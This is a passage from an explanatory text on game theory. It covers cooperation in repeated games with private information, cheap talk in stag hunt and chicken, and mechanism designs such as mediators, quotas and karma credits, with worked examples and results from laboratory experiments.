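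At least some of this cooperation was strategic. In After100, subjects stayed out about 40% of the time for most of the game, but only 23% in the second-to-last round and 5% in the last.

Riyanto and Roy (2017) found a similar pattern in groups of three, who received a shared benefit if enough of them contributed. Players took turns contributing when everyone had the same endowment, but seldom did when endowments were private or when taking turns would have been inefficient.

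### How much repetition helps

Kaplan and Ruffle had no one-round treatment, so their results don't show how much of the cooperation came from repetition. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1994), in *Repeated Play, Cooperation and Coordination*, directly compared one-round and repeated play in a public good game. Each player had a private cost of contributing, drawn from a distribution that everyone knew. In theory, repeated play could support much higher group earnings than the one-round equilibrium.

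Subjects who met only once contributed 29% of the time, and those who met repeatedly contributed 40%. The repeated games lasted at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2004) quotes Palfrey and Rosenthal's conclusion that repetition leads to more cooperation, "but not by much."

Repetition had a larger effect in Dal Bó's own experiment, a prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs. Subjects cooperated 9% of the time in a single round and 38% when each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. Hidden costs may explain part of the difference between the two experiments, but the games also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that the gain from repetition in their experiment depended on how well players could monitor each other's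 strategies. This fits the higher entry rates on low numbers in Never, where a player couldn't tell a greedy partner from a lucky one.

### Trading favors

Players can trade turns instead of following a fixed order, so that a player who yields in one round gains a claim on the next. In the earlier chicken example, if player 1 has the first turn in each pair of rounds and player 2 has the second, player 1 may offer to swap before the first round, and player 2 may accept.

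If player 1 keeps her turn, she gets h now and −1 in the next round. If she swaps, she gets −1 now and an average of 1.5 in the next round. With h = 1.2, swapping is better if −1 + 1.5δ > 1.2 − δ, which requires δ > 0.88. With h = 1.8, she keeps her turn. Player 2 faces the reverse choice, so when δ > 0.88 he accepts a swap if his h is 1.8 and refuses if it is 1.2. They therefore swap only when player 1's h is 1.2 and player 2's is 1.8. For very patient players, each swap gives both players a gain of about 0.3, which raises their average payoff from 0.25 to 0.2875, halfway to the best possible.

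Neither player gains by making a false offer, because an offer lowers the payoff of the player who makes it if the other accepts. Repayment is also reliable in this example, because player 2 expects player 1 to play hawk in the second round and so does best to swerve.

The trade has limits, though. An impatient player would rather have a small prize now than a larger one later. A claim is also worth only an average prize, because nobody knows today what they will want tomorrow. If players save claims for rounds in which they really need the prize, debts can build up, and a debtor may prefer to end the relationship.

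Kaplan and Ruffle's game illustrates this last limit, because entering is always tempting. Suppose a player owes several turns in a row, and that the pair will then go back to alternating, starting with her. If she cheats, both enter in every later round. When she draws a 5, she will still honor a debt of up to one turn at δ = 0.8, three at δ = 0.9 and seven at δ = 0.95. A player who has reached the limit can't borrow another turn, so the prize sometimes goes to the player who values it less.

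Favors also work badly when players don't talk. In the chicken example, a player who silently gives up her turn usually wastes it, because her partner expects her to play hawk and swerves as well. Kaplan and Ruffle describe a silent version for their own game, in which each player enters exactly once every two rounds. She enters in the first round if she draws 3 or more, and waits for the second if she draws 1 or 2. This works even if players never see each other's numbers, because each only has to count the other's entries.

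They calculate that this requires a δ above 0.968, because a player who has already entered may draw a 5 in a round when both are supposed to stay out. But at such a high δ, a player who draws a 3 in the first round does better by waiting, which gives her an expected payoff of more than 2.1, than by entering, which gives her 1.8, and her partner can't tell that she has departed from the plan. The plan becomes an equilibrium if players who draw a 3 enter immediately about half the time. Each player then averages about 1.2 a round, more than the 1 from always entering but well below the 1.5 from taking turns.

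Firms that can talk have more options. Kaplan and Ruffle cite a model by the economists Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell in which two firms compete on price and privately learn their costs each period. The firms can announce their costs and can collude so that only the lower-cost firm produces.

Strangers can't easily keep track of who owes whom. *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange*, by Camera and Casari, describes an experiment in which anonymous subjects sometimes needed help and sometimes could give it at a cost. The subjects didn't manage to exchange help over time until the experimenters introduced worthless tokens, which could be traded for help. A fixed pair can remember its debts without tokens, although formal quotas and credits can make larger trades possible.

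### When types last for a while

If types persist from one round to the next, a player's action today helps predict how they will play later. Escobar and Llanes (2015), in *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, study two partners who can't talk to each other. One has a private cost that changes from time to time, and a break in cooperation can signal that the cost has risen.

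In each round, two partners each decide whether to invest in a joint project. Suppose each gets 5 if both invest and 1.5 if only one does. Player 2's cost of investing is 4. Player 1's cost is either 4 or 8, and only he knows which. When his cost is low, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which joint investment gives each player 1. When his cost is high, joint investment gives the pair a total of −2, so neither should invest.

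Let a low cost continue into the next round with probability 0.8 and a high cost with probability 0.9, so that the cost is low a third of the time. If both could see it, they would invest together whenever it was low, for an average total of 0.67 a round. Without that information, they have two main ways to cooperate:

- Player 1 invests when his cost is low, and player 2 copies what he did in the previous round. Escobar and Llanes call this reactive signaling.
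- After player 1 fails to invest, both stop for a fixed number of rounds and then try again. They call this time-off.

Reactive signaling gives an average total of 0.40 in this example, and the best time-off rule gives about 0.29. Under reactive signaling, one partner invests alone each time the cost changes, and each of those rounds loses 1 in total. If lone investment were less wasteful, time-off could be better, because a short pause would cost little and player 1 wouldn't need to invest alone to restart the project. (The formula that Escobar and Llanes print for the reactive payoff counts this loss only when the cost rises. Their condition for cooperation correctly counts it when the cost falls as well.)

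Player 2's behavior under reactive signaling is the same as tit-for-tat. This doesn't require a commitment type, because copying player 1 is an efficient response to ordinary hidden costs.

Player 1 might be tempted to claim that his cost is high when it isn't, so player 2 forgives each failure to invest but keeps count. If player 1 fails to invest much more often than expected from the known probabilities, both players stop cooperating for good. Escobar and Llanes prove that this approach lets sufficiently patient players come as close as they like to the best silent plan.

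Their opening example comes from the First World War. Soldiers in opposing trenches often held their fire as long as the other side did the same, but commanders sometimes ordered raids. The soldiers who were raided couldn't tell whether the other side had chosen to break the truce or was following orders. They usually retaliated for a while, and then both sides held their fire again.

Patience alone doesn't make up for the lack of communication. Even as δ approaches 1, the partners in the example get only 0.40 instead of 0.67. If a low cost continued only half the time, the losses from lone investment would cancel all the gains, and the partners would do best never to invest. If they could exchange messages before each round, they could reach the full 0.67, by the theorem of Escobar and Toikka. Escobar and Llanes also show that the loss from not communicating disappears as rounds become very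 short, because types then change so rarely that the occasional signal barely reduces payoffs.

### Peace when views differ slightly

In a long relationship that resembles stag hunt, each player needs to be confident that the other sees the situation in nearly the same way, though they don't need to work out whose turn it is. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) examine what happens when the value of peace changes slightly each round and each side gets its own, very accurate estimate of it. Their model applies the idea of a global game to a long relationship.

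In their model, two groups choose in each round whether to stay peaceful or attack. If both are peaceful, each gets π and the game continues. Any attack starts a conflict. A group that attacks a peaceful opponent gets a total of F, a group that is attacked while peaceful gets S, and each gets W if both attack at once, where F > W > S. If everyone knows the payoffs, peace can last as long as

π/(1 − δ) ≥ F.

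Only the temptation to attack matters, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects to be attacked. But when the groups' estimates of π differ even slightly, each has to consider that the other may have seen a lower value and decided to attack. For peace to survive between evenly matched groups, the condition becomes

π/(1 − δ) − F > W − S.

The extra term, W − S, is what a group loses by staying peaceful when the other attacks. It remains in the condition even as the errors shrink toward zero. As in a single-round global game, a group at the cutoff expects a hostile move with probability one half, so the gain from keeping the peace with a peaceful neighbor has to outweigh W − S.

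These conditions also apply to the common matrix when a conflict means that both play hawk in every later round. With common knowledge, peace can last if h is at most δc, as before. With slightly different views, h must be below

(c − (1 − δ)d)/(2 − δ).

| δ | Highest h for peace, common knowledge | Highest h for peace, slightly different views |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
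| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The table uses c = 1 and d = 3. The first row is for a single round, where −1 is the global-game cutoff found earlier. Patience narrows the gap because an attack hurts an unprepared victim only once, while the benefits of peace recur every round. Both sides attacking immediately remains an equilibrium throughout.

The loss from being attacked while peaceful, d, does not affect peace under common knowledge, but it does when views differ. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a new weapon raises c from 1 to 1.1 and d from 3 to 5. Under common knowledge, the weapon strengthens deterrence, and the highest h compatible with peace rises from 0.9 to 0.99. With slightly different views, that limit falls from 0.64 to 0.55 because each side is more afraid of being hit first.

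Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have prevented direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons have fueled civil wars. Very destructive weapons make attacking unattractive even to the side that strikes first, but less destructive ones may mainly make waiting more dangerous. In their model, a promise of outside intervention can also support peace, even if help would come late, because it reduces the harm to a group that is attacked. Under common knowledge, late intervention can only weaken deterrence, because it reduces the attacker's losses from war.

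Experiments on repeated games suggest that people respond to this kind of risk and that some tolerate it better than others. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that subjects who chose stag in a simple stag hunt were significantly more likely to cooperate in games with no fixed end.

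## Talking before playing

Suppose two stag hunters can talk before they set out. Each can say "dove" or "hawk," but the words don't directly affect either hunter's payoff, and nobody can check or enforce them. Economists call this cheap talk. If both hunters would like to catch the stag, they could presumably agree to hunt it.

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that players learn nothing from such an agreement about what the other will do. In his example, which matches the common matrix with h = −1, c = 1 and d = 9, two doves get 0 each, two hawks get −2 each, a lone hawk gets −1 and a lone dove gets −9. A player wants the other to play dove even if she intends to play hawk herself, because she then gets −1 instead of −2. She would therefore say "dove" whatever she intends to play, so her saying it is no evidence of what she will do.

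The objection applies to every type in the matrix. When the other player switches from hawk to dove, a hawk gains c and a dove gains d. A player who plans to play hawk therefore gains by lying unless c is zero, as in the original fable, where a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does.

### How talk can stop a spiral

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found a way around the objection. Each player wants the other to play dove, but most players also want to know what the other will do so that they can match it. Some types care more about matching than others do, so different types have a reason to send different messages.

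In their model, types are independent, there are no dominant doves, and nobody's h is above c. They also assume that d times the share of types at least as hostile as h is never below c − h, which a uniform distribution satisfies. Under these assumptions, without talk, the spiral of fear makes everyone play hawk, however rare dominant hawks are.

Now let both players say "dove" or "hawk" at the same moment before they act. If c is small enough, there is an equilibrium with three groups:

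- Very tough types, who have the highest values of h, say "dove" and then play hawk.
- Fairly tough types say "hawk."
- Normal types, who have the lowest values of h, say "dove" and play dove if the other player also said "dove."

If one player says "hawk" and the other says "dove," both play hawk. If both say "hawk," both play dove, because only fairly tough types say "hawk," and they are willing to cooperate with each other.

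For example, let c = 0.01 and d = 3, with h uniform on [−0.99, 0.01], so that 1% of players are dominant hawks. The very tough types, about 5% of players, then have h above −0.04. The fairly tough types, about 17%, have h between −0.20 and −0.04, and the rest are normal. The table shows the expected payoffs of one type from each group.

| h | Say "hawk" | Say "dove," then play hawk | Say "dove" and mean it | No talk |
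|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.025 | **−0.022** | −0.147 | −0.030 |
| −0.1 | **−0.092** | −0.102 | −0.161 | −0.110 |
| −0.5 | −0.426 | −0.502 | **−0.227** | −0.510 |

The very tough player will play hawk anyway, so she says whatever makes the other player most likely to play dove. The normal player would lose a lot in an arms race, so she accepts a small risk of meeting a liar to avoid it. The fairly tough player finds that risk too high, since playing dove against a hawk loses 3. By saying "hawk," she ensures that she and her opponent make the same choice, and if her opponent is also fairly tough, they both play dove.

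The fairly tough types also stop the spiral by separating themselves from the other types. The spiral can't spread without them, and if both players say "dove", neither is fairly tough. The chance that the other player is very tough is then about 6%, so playing dove is best for anyone with h below −0.17, which includes every normal type.

A simpler code, in which every type above some value of h says "hawk" and every type below it says "dove," would fail. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both players would certainly play hawk under it. The most hostile types would not want to say "hawk," because doing so would reveal that they are among the most hostile.

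As c shrinks, dominant hawks become rarer and the chance of an arms race approaches zero. In the next table, d stays at 3 and the range of h still has width 1.

| Dominant hawks | Both play dove | Only one plays hawk | Both play hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 7% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 96% | 1% | 3% |

Without talk, both players would play hawk every time in all three rows. With talk, the chance of an arms race falls from 28% to 3% only when dominant hawks become a hundred times rarer, and in this example the equilibrium doesn't exist if they make up more than about 2.2% of players.

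It is always an equilibrium for the players to ignore what they hear, which theorists call babbling, and then everyone plays hawk as before. Another equilibrium has the same three groups but many more fairly tough types, and with 1% dominant hawks, both players play dove only 49% of the time. The theory does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

Normal types also have to accept that dominant hawks will sometimes exploit them. A dominant hawk will never reveal himself if doing so makes his opponent arm, so any talk that sometimes prevents an arms race must sometimes let him arm against a peaceful opponent. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935, as an example of an insincere dove, and Churchill, who proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, as a sincere one.

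### When a third party speaks

Talk by outsiders can do harm. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who knows player 1's type and can send a public message before the two players act. Everyone knows whether the extremist is a provocateur, who wants player 1 to play hawk, or a pacifist, who wants player 1 to play dove. Both kinds of extremist want player 2 to play dove.

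In the stag hunt with types uniform on [−2.5, 0.2], c = 1 and d = 3, 29% of players play hawk if nobody speaks. A provocation alarms player 2, so it is worth making only if it changes player 1's choice from dove to hawk. In equilibrium, the provocateur makes it when player 1's h is between −1.63 and −1.01. Player 2 therefore expects player 1 to play hawk after a provocation, and plays hawk himself unless he is a dominant dove. He plays hawk with probability 81%, which gives player 1 good reason to play hawk too.

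Silence is also bad news for player 2, because it means that player 1 is not one of these moderates, who would have played dove if unprovoked. So player 2 plays hawk 50% of the time even without provocation. Every type of both players would be better off without the provocateur.

After a provocation, both players know that player 1 is a moderate, and they could still agree to stay calm. But Aumann's objection applies here too, because a player planning to play hawk would also urge the other to stay calm. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak at home.

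In chicken, the provocateur is powerless because anything that makes player 2 more likely to play hawk makes player 1 more likely to back down, the opposite of what the provocateur wants. A pacifist, who is powerless in the stag hunt, can use this reaction to get player 1 to back down. With c = 3, d = 1 and types uniform on [−0.5, 2.5], the pacifist holds a peace rally when player 1's h is between 1.23 and 1.67. Player 2 takes the rally as a sign that player 1 will back down and plays hawk 83% of the time, so player 1 backs down.

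| | Both play dove | Both play hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, nobody speaks | 51% | 8% |
| Stag hunt with a provocateur | 16% | 41% |
| Chicken, nobody speaks | 25% | 25% |
| Chicken with a pacifist | 25% | 17% |

The pacifist prevents some crashes here, but every type of player 1 does worse than without the pacifist, while every type of player 2 does better. Baliga and Sjöström note that, in general, a pacifist could raise or lower the chance of peace.

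### Why threats are hard to believe in chicken

If a driver says "I will drive straight" and the other driver believes her, he will swerve, so she will want to drive straight. But she wants him to believe her even if she plans to swerve.

Suppose c = 3, d = 1 and h = 1 for both drivers, and everyone expects a driver who says "hawk" to get her way if the other says "dove." If they say the same thing, they play the coin-tossing equilibrium, which is worth −0.5 to each. If the other driver says "dove," a driver gets 1 by saying "hawk" and −0.5 by saying "dove." If the other says "hawk," she gets −0.5 by saying "hawk" and −1 by saying "dove." Both drivers therefore always say "hawk," and neither learns anything from hearing it.

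When preferences are hidden, a player can gain by lying about them. In the earlier example where h is 1.2 or 1.8 with equal chance, suppose both players announce their types, the one who claims the higher h plays hawk, and a coin toss settles ties. If the other player is truthful, a player with h = 1.2 expects −0.45 from telling the truth and 0.65 from claiming 1.8.

The players can still use talk to settle who gives way, as long as the result does not depend on what they claim about themselves. For example, each could choose "odd" or "even" at random and say it simultaneously, with player 1 playing hawk if the words match and player 2 playing hawk if they differ. Neither can influence the odds, and neither gains by ignoring the result. Each averages 0.25, the same as if they took turns. To give the prize to the player who values it more, they need a way to penalize exaggeration, such as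 a mediator with power over the outcome.

### Paying to be believed

In a stag hunt, charging player 1 to send a message can separate peaceful players from hostile ones. Let c = 1 and d = 3, and let each player be peaceful (h = −1) with probability 0.8 and hostile (h = 2) otherwise. Suppose both players expect hawk unless player 1 pays to send a reassuring message. If she pays and player 2 believes her, he plays dove when he is peaceful. A peaceful player 1 then gets −0.6 instead of −2, so she would pay up to 1.4. A hostile player 1 gets 1.8 instead of 1, so she would pay at most 0.8. At any price between 0.8 and 1.4, only peaceful players pay, and player 2 is right to believe them.

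A display of toughness that lowers a player's own payoff can work in chicken, but the loss uses up most of the gain. If a player would otherwise have to swerve, making the other player swerve is worth h + d. With d = 1, that is 2.2 to a player with h = 1.2 and 2.8 to one with h = 1.8. The display must lower the player's payoff by at least 2.2 to deter the weaker type from using it, so the stronger type gains at most 0.6.

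*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) studies reassurance in a long rivalry between two groups. Each group is permanently either normal or bad, and bad groups always play hawk. In every period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other in a stag hunt. The younger player sees the older one's action, sometimes incorrectly, and remembers what he saw when he becomes the older player in the next period. Before acting, the older player can give up some payoff to send a private message of reassurance.

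In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's equilibrium, older members of normal groups sometimes give up some of their payoff to send reassurance, but only if they remember a hostile act. Members of bad groups imitate them just often enough to leave the receiver undecided. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that private reassurance makes conflicts between normal groups start less often without changing how long they last. A conflict ends only when a younger player mistakes a hawk for a dove. If that happens 5% of the time, the average conflict lasts 20 periods.

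The results change if messages sometimes leak. A leaked success can lead everyone to expect peace from then on, and a leaked failure can lead them to expect hostility. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue that even when hostility isn't permanent, leaked failures can prolong a conflict by making later receivers more suspicious. They recommend private channels unless the public is likely to respond to one success by cooperating.

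Two steps in the argument fail, however. A player with a peaceful memory thinks the other group is less likely to be bad, so she expects more from reassurance than an alarmed player does. If alarmed players are only just willing to make the sacrifice that reassurance requires, she should be eager to, but the proof reverses this inequality. And when messages require little sacrifice, the sender is supposed to reassure the receiver and then attack, but a receiver who understood this plan would not be undecided. The result about longer conflicts relies on this second case.

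The claims about how often conflicts start and how long they last are therefore best treated as conjectures. The prediction that lasting peace or lasting hostility will follow a leak is better supported, because both are equilibria between two normal groups and a public event can give everyone the same reason to expect one of them.

### Preparations that the other side can see

Hunters can also look at each other's equipment. In Kuhle (2026), *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, each player prepares for either stag or hare and then gets a noisy signal of what the other has prepared. If both are content, they carry out their plans. Otherwise both start again, and the delay slightly reduces their payoffs. Payoffs are known, so each player needs to find out only what the other has prepared.

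Kuhle also assumes that in each round a player has a small chance of preparing for the stag by mistake. The other player can exploit this by preparing for the stag every time and refusing to go ahead until she sees that her partner has done the same. If signals are accurate and delays do little harm, waiting for a mistake is better than settling for the hare. Kuhle proves that in every equilibrium the players then almost certainly end up hunting the stag together, even when hunting the hare is risk dominant.

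Kuhle's formula gives a strong guarantee of cooperation only if signals are very accurate and delays reduce payoffs very little. Suppose two stag hunters get 4 each, a player who hunts hare while the other hunts stag gets 3, and mistakes happen 1% of the time. If signals are right 99.99% of the time and each delay reduces the payoff by 0.01%, the formula guarantees at least a 92% probability of joint stag hunting. With 99.9% accuracy and a 0.1% loss per delay, the guarantee falls to 34%. With 99% accuracy and a 1% loss, the formula guarantees nothing, although the players might still cooperate.

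Each player must also be able to stop the hunt. If either can force it to begin at no cost, all the equilibria of the original stag hunt return. The model therefore describes a joint project better than an arms race, since a government usually can't veto an attack it sees its rival preparing.

### In the laboratory

In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) compared talk with observation in both games. Subjects played ten rounds, each against a new partner. In one treatment, a randomly chosen member of each pair told her partner which action she intended to take. In another, one member saw what her partner had done in the previous round.

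| | Neither | Talk | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: subjects who played dove | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Stag hunt: pairs who chose the same action | 51% | 84% | 67% |
| Chicken: subjects who played dove | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| Chicken: pairs who chose different actions | 48% | 53% | 44% |

In the stag hunt, 92% of subjects who said "dove" played dove, and so did 98% of those who heard it. In chicken, only 62% of subjects who said "dove" and 43% of those who said "hawk" played the move they had announced. Subjects who heard "hawk" still played hawk 70% of the time, and they lost nothing by this on average because most of those who said "hawk" played dove.

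The stag hunt result is weaker evidence against Aumann's argument than it looks. Choosing hare gave a player 55 points whatever the other player did, so c was zero and subjects had no reason to lie. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, varied the payoffs and found that talk helped less when players had a strict preference about what their opponent chose, which is consistent with Aumann's argument.

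Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the arms race model with 160 subjects, who played once and in some treatments could first exchange written messages. Messages made subjects less likely to play hawk, even in games where the only equilibrium without communication was for everyone to play hawk. But when subjects couldn't communicate, they played hawk about as often whether or not the condition for the spiral held, so messages reduced aggression among people who did not seem to be caught in the spiral. The experiment is also not a close test of the three-group equilibrium, because subjects could write whatever they liked. Khan also tested provocation by a third party, which increased hawkish play in some treatments, but never significantly.

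### Testing a proposed message

Whether a message can work depends on what each type of sender would gain if the receiver believed it, including the types for whom it is false. It also depends on whether anything would stop those types from sending it.

Suppose a government says that it is not mobilizing. Let c = 1 and d = 3, and suppose the receiver is known to have h = −1. The sender is hostile, with h = 2, with probability 0.6, and otherwise has h = −1. If the receiver believes the message, she plays dove, and a hostile sender gets 2 instead of 1. Nothing stops him from lying, so both types make the same claim. The receiver still faces a 60% chance of a hawk, and she plays hawk because she would play dove only if that chance were at most 50%.

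A fee of between 1 and 2 for sending the message would solve the problem, because only a peaceful sender would pay it. She gains 2 from being believed, since she gets 0 instead of −2, while a hostile sender gains only 1.

Inspectors who catch half of all false claims would also be enough, even though they would not deter lying. The receiver plays hawk against a hostile sender who is caught, just as if he had told the truth, so he loses nothing by lying. But only 43% of the claims that pass inspection are then false, which is low enough for the receiver to play dove.

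## Designing a mechanism that reaches efficient outcomes

In the chicken example with c = 3 and d = 1, where h is 1.2 or 1.8 with equal chance, players who take turns average 0.25 each. They would average 0.325 each if the one with the higher h always played hawk. To do this, they need a reason to be honest about h, which cheap talk doesn't give them but a mechanism can. A mechanism is a rule that turns the players' reports or bids into recommended actions, payments or credits. Either a mediator or the players can run it.

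### Four tests

The designer first chooses a target, which is an outcome for every pair of types, and then checks it against four requirements:

- Truthful reporting: no type gains by reporting another type.
- Obedience: each player does best to follow the recommended action.
- Participation: every type does at least as well as it would by refusing to take part.
- Budget: the payments add up to zero or leave a surplus, so no outsider has to subsidize them.

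A player could also lie first and disobey afterwards, so the designer has to check the first two requirements together as well as separately.

Because of the revelation principle, auctions, haggling and long exchanges of messages don't need separate study. For any equilibrium of such a procedure, a mediator could ask each player for her type and then carry out that type's strategy on her behalf. If a player gained by lying to the mediator, she would also have gained by copying another type's strategy in the original procedure, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Therefore, if honest reports to a mediator can't produce the target, no equilibrium of any other procedure can.

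van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, use this principle to rule out some tempting targets. In their example, two people must give an indivisible dollar to one of them, and each gets 25 cents if they can't agree. If everyone knew how much each disliked risk, standard bargaining theories would give the more risk-averse person a better chance of the dollar, because a certain 25 cents appeals more to her. If this is private, and both are known to prefer a fair coin toss to disagreement, the only symmetric and efficient rule is the coin toss. Otherwise each would claim whatever attitude gave the better odds. Similarly, if two drivers differ only in how much they privately fear a crash, and these fears are independent, no efficient rule can favor the braver one.

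### Private recommendations

A mediator can help even when the players have no private information to report. Suppose c = 3, d = 1 and both players are known to have h = 0.5. The pair does best when both play dove, but each would then gain 0.5 by switching to hawk. If they toss a coin to decide who plays hawk, each averages −0.25, the same as when they randomize independently.

A mediator can draw one of five cards at random and tell each player only her own action. Three cards assign dove to both players, one assigns hawk only to player 1, and one assigns hawk only to player 2. A player told to play dove knows that one of the four cards that could have been drawn assigns hawk to the other player. She expects −0.25 from dove and 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × (−2.5) = −0.25 from hawk, so she has no reason to disobey. Each player now averages −0.1. The plan would fail if both players could see the card,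 because a player who was sure the other would play dove would play hawk.

Aumann introduced this idea, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. If types are private, the players first report them to the mediator. When each player does best by reporting honestly and following the mediator's recommendation, theorists call the result a communication equilibrium.

### A fee for claiming to be high

In the earlier example where h is 1.2 or 1.8, a mediator can apply the rule that failed as cheap talk, in which the player who reports the higher h plays hawk and a coin toss settles ties. Neither player gains by disobeying the mediator, because one hawk and one dove is an equilibrium of the round whatever the two types are.

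Low types still have an incentive to lie. Whatever the other player reports, claiming to be high raises a player's chance of being the hawk by one half. A player gains h + 1 from being the hawk instead of the dove, so the claim raises their expected payoff by (h + 1)/2, which is 1.1 for a low type and 1.4 for a high type. Everyone therefore claims to be high, and the mediator has to choose the hawk by tossing a coin.

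If players must pay a fee of between 1.1 and 1.4 to claim to be a high type, only high types will do so. The budget balances if the fee goes to the other player. The payment a player receives depends only on the other player's report, so it doesn't affect her incentive to report truthfully. The table shows expected payoffs.

| Type | Honest, no fee | Honest, fee of 1.25 | Lying, fee of 1.25 | No mediator |
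|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1.2 | −0.45 | 0.175 | 0.025 | −0.6 |
| h = 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.475 | 0.325 | 0 |

The last column shows the symmetric equilibrium of a single round. Players who would otherwise toss a coin expect 0.1 with a low h and 0.4 with a high h, and both types still do better with the mediator. Any fee between 1.1 and 1.4 leaves each type at least as well off as a coin toss would.

A badly chosen fee does little harm, because a coin toss then decides. If the fee is too low, both types claim to be high and the payments cancel. If it is too high, neither type makes the claim.

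Without payments, no mediator can raise the average above 0.25 in a single round of this example. The mediator could discourage false claims by sometimes letting two players crash when both claim to be high, or by sometimes making a high type swerve for a low one. But any such deterrent lowers the average by more than better matching raises it. The alternative to payments is to repeat the game and make players' payoffs in later rounds depend on their current claims.

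### Quotas on "high" reports

If types change from round to round, the players can limit how often each may claim to be a high type. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved that linking enough independent decisions with such limits makes the losses from private information negligible.

In the example, suppose each player must report "high" in exactly half the rounds. A low type who reports "high" today still gains 1.1, but she uses up a report that would be worth 1.4 in a round when her h is 1.8, so she prefers to save it.

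The quota sometimes forces a player to lie, because their h may be high in more or fewer than half the rounds. If players are patient and lie only when the quota forces them to, the results are as follows.

| Rounds linked | Share of a player's reports that are false | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.288 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.297 |
| 20 | 9% | 0.312 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.319 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.323 |

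The share of false reports falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, which is the general bound Jackson and Sonnenschein give. For bargaining between two people, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined rule whose losses shrink exponentially. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one bound in the original paper, but the theorem still holds.

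The quota also protects an honest player from one who lies. Her high rounds fall at random, and her opponent must report "high" in half of all rounds, so he can't concentrate his claims on the rounds when she needs the prize. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that an honest player gets nearly the target payoff whatever the other player does, and that every equilibrium comes close to the target when many rounds are linked.

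Impatience limits how many rounds the players can usefully link. At δ = 0.9, a claim saved for three rounds is worth at most 1.4 × 0.9³ = 1.02 today, less than the 1.1 the player gets by wasting it now. An unlucky player may also regret joining. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's solution, each player may reject the whole package once the reports are in, but not single decisions. If players could reject single decisions, they could lie selectively and back out of the results they disliked.

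Their theorem also assumes that types are independent from one decision to the next. *A Folk Theorem with Markovian Private Information*, an earlier version of Escobar and Toikka's 2013 paper, drops this assumption. For types that persist for a while, it builds a similar mechanism without payments, then lets the players run it themselves by announcing their types to each other. Very patient players can get as close as they like to any efficient payoffs above what each can guarantee alone. The proof assumes that each player knows their own payoffs and that the two players' types change independently of each other.

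If no mediator enforces the plan and hawk is dominant for some types, threats are needed to make players obey. The example needs no threats. Averaging also takes longer when types persist. If each type lasts into the next round with probability 0.9, the players need about nine times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy as with independent draws.

### Credits and karma

A quota has to match the true chance of a high type, but credits can adjust to it. Suppose the two players in the example start with one credit each. If one reports "high" and the other "low," the first plays hawk and gives the second a credit. If the reports match, a coin toss decides who plays hawk, and neither player gives up a credit. A player without credits must report "low."

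A player who reports "high" always ends up with one credit fewer than if she had reported "low", because she either gives up a credit or misses one that the other player would have given her. To a very patient player, a first credit is worth about 1.36 and a second about 1.29. Both values lie between 1.1 and 1.4, so a credit can replace the fee. Honest reporting is an equilibrium when δ is at least about 0.923, and each player then averages about 0.306 in the long run.

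Karma mechanisms extend this to large groups and variable bids. People bid karma credits for a resource, the winners pay their bids, and everyone shares the proceeds. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled experiment on a karma mechanism. It also cites the example of food banks in the United States, which bid "shares" for donated food.

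The experiment had 400 participants, recruited online and divided into 20 groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, software randomly paired the members of each group and privately showed each person how much the resource was worth to them that round. In some groups, the value was 5 with probability one half and otherwise 1. In the others, it was 9 with probability one quarter and otherwise 1. Everyone started with 9 units of karma. Half the groups could bid any amount they held, and the other half could bid only nothing or half their karma. The table gives the average result across the five groups in each treatment, and the gain from always giving the resource to the person who valued it more.

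| High value | Bids allowed | Gain over random allocation | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing or half | 5.1% | 33% |
| 5 | Any amount | 5.4% | 33% |
| 9 | Nothing or half | 10.7% | 50% |
| 9 | Any amount | 8.3% | 50% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than random allocation, but they achieved only about a sixth to a fifth of the possible gain. In the theoretical equilibrium, they would have achieved nearly all of it. The main mistake was bidding too much when the resource was worth only 1.

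Elokda and colleagues report that 90% of participants did better under karma than under random allocation when people are compared by rank, for example the tenth who did worst under karma with the tenth who would have done worst under random allocation. At least a quarter of participants scored below what random allocation would have given them on average, but about half would score below that average under random allocation itself. The lowest tenth did worse under karma, largely because it included most of the 23 people who dropped out, whose bids then counted as zero.

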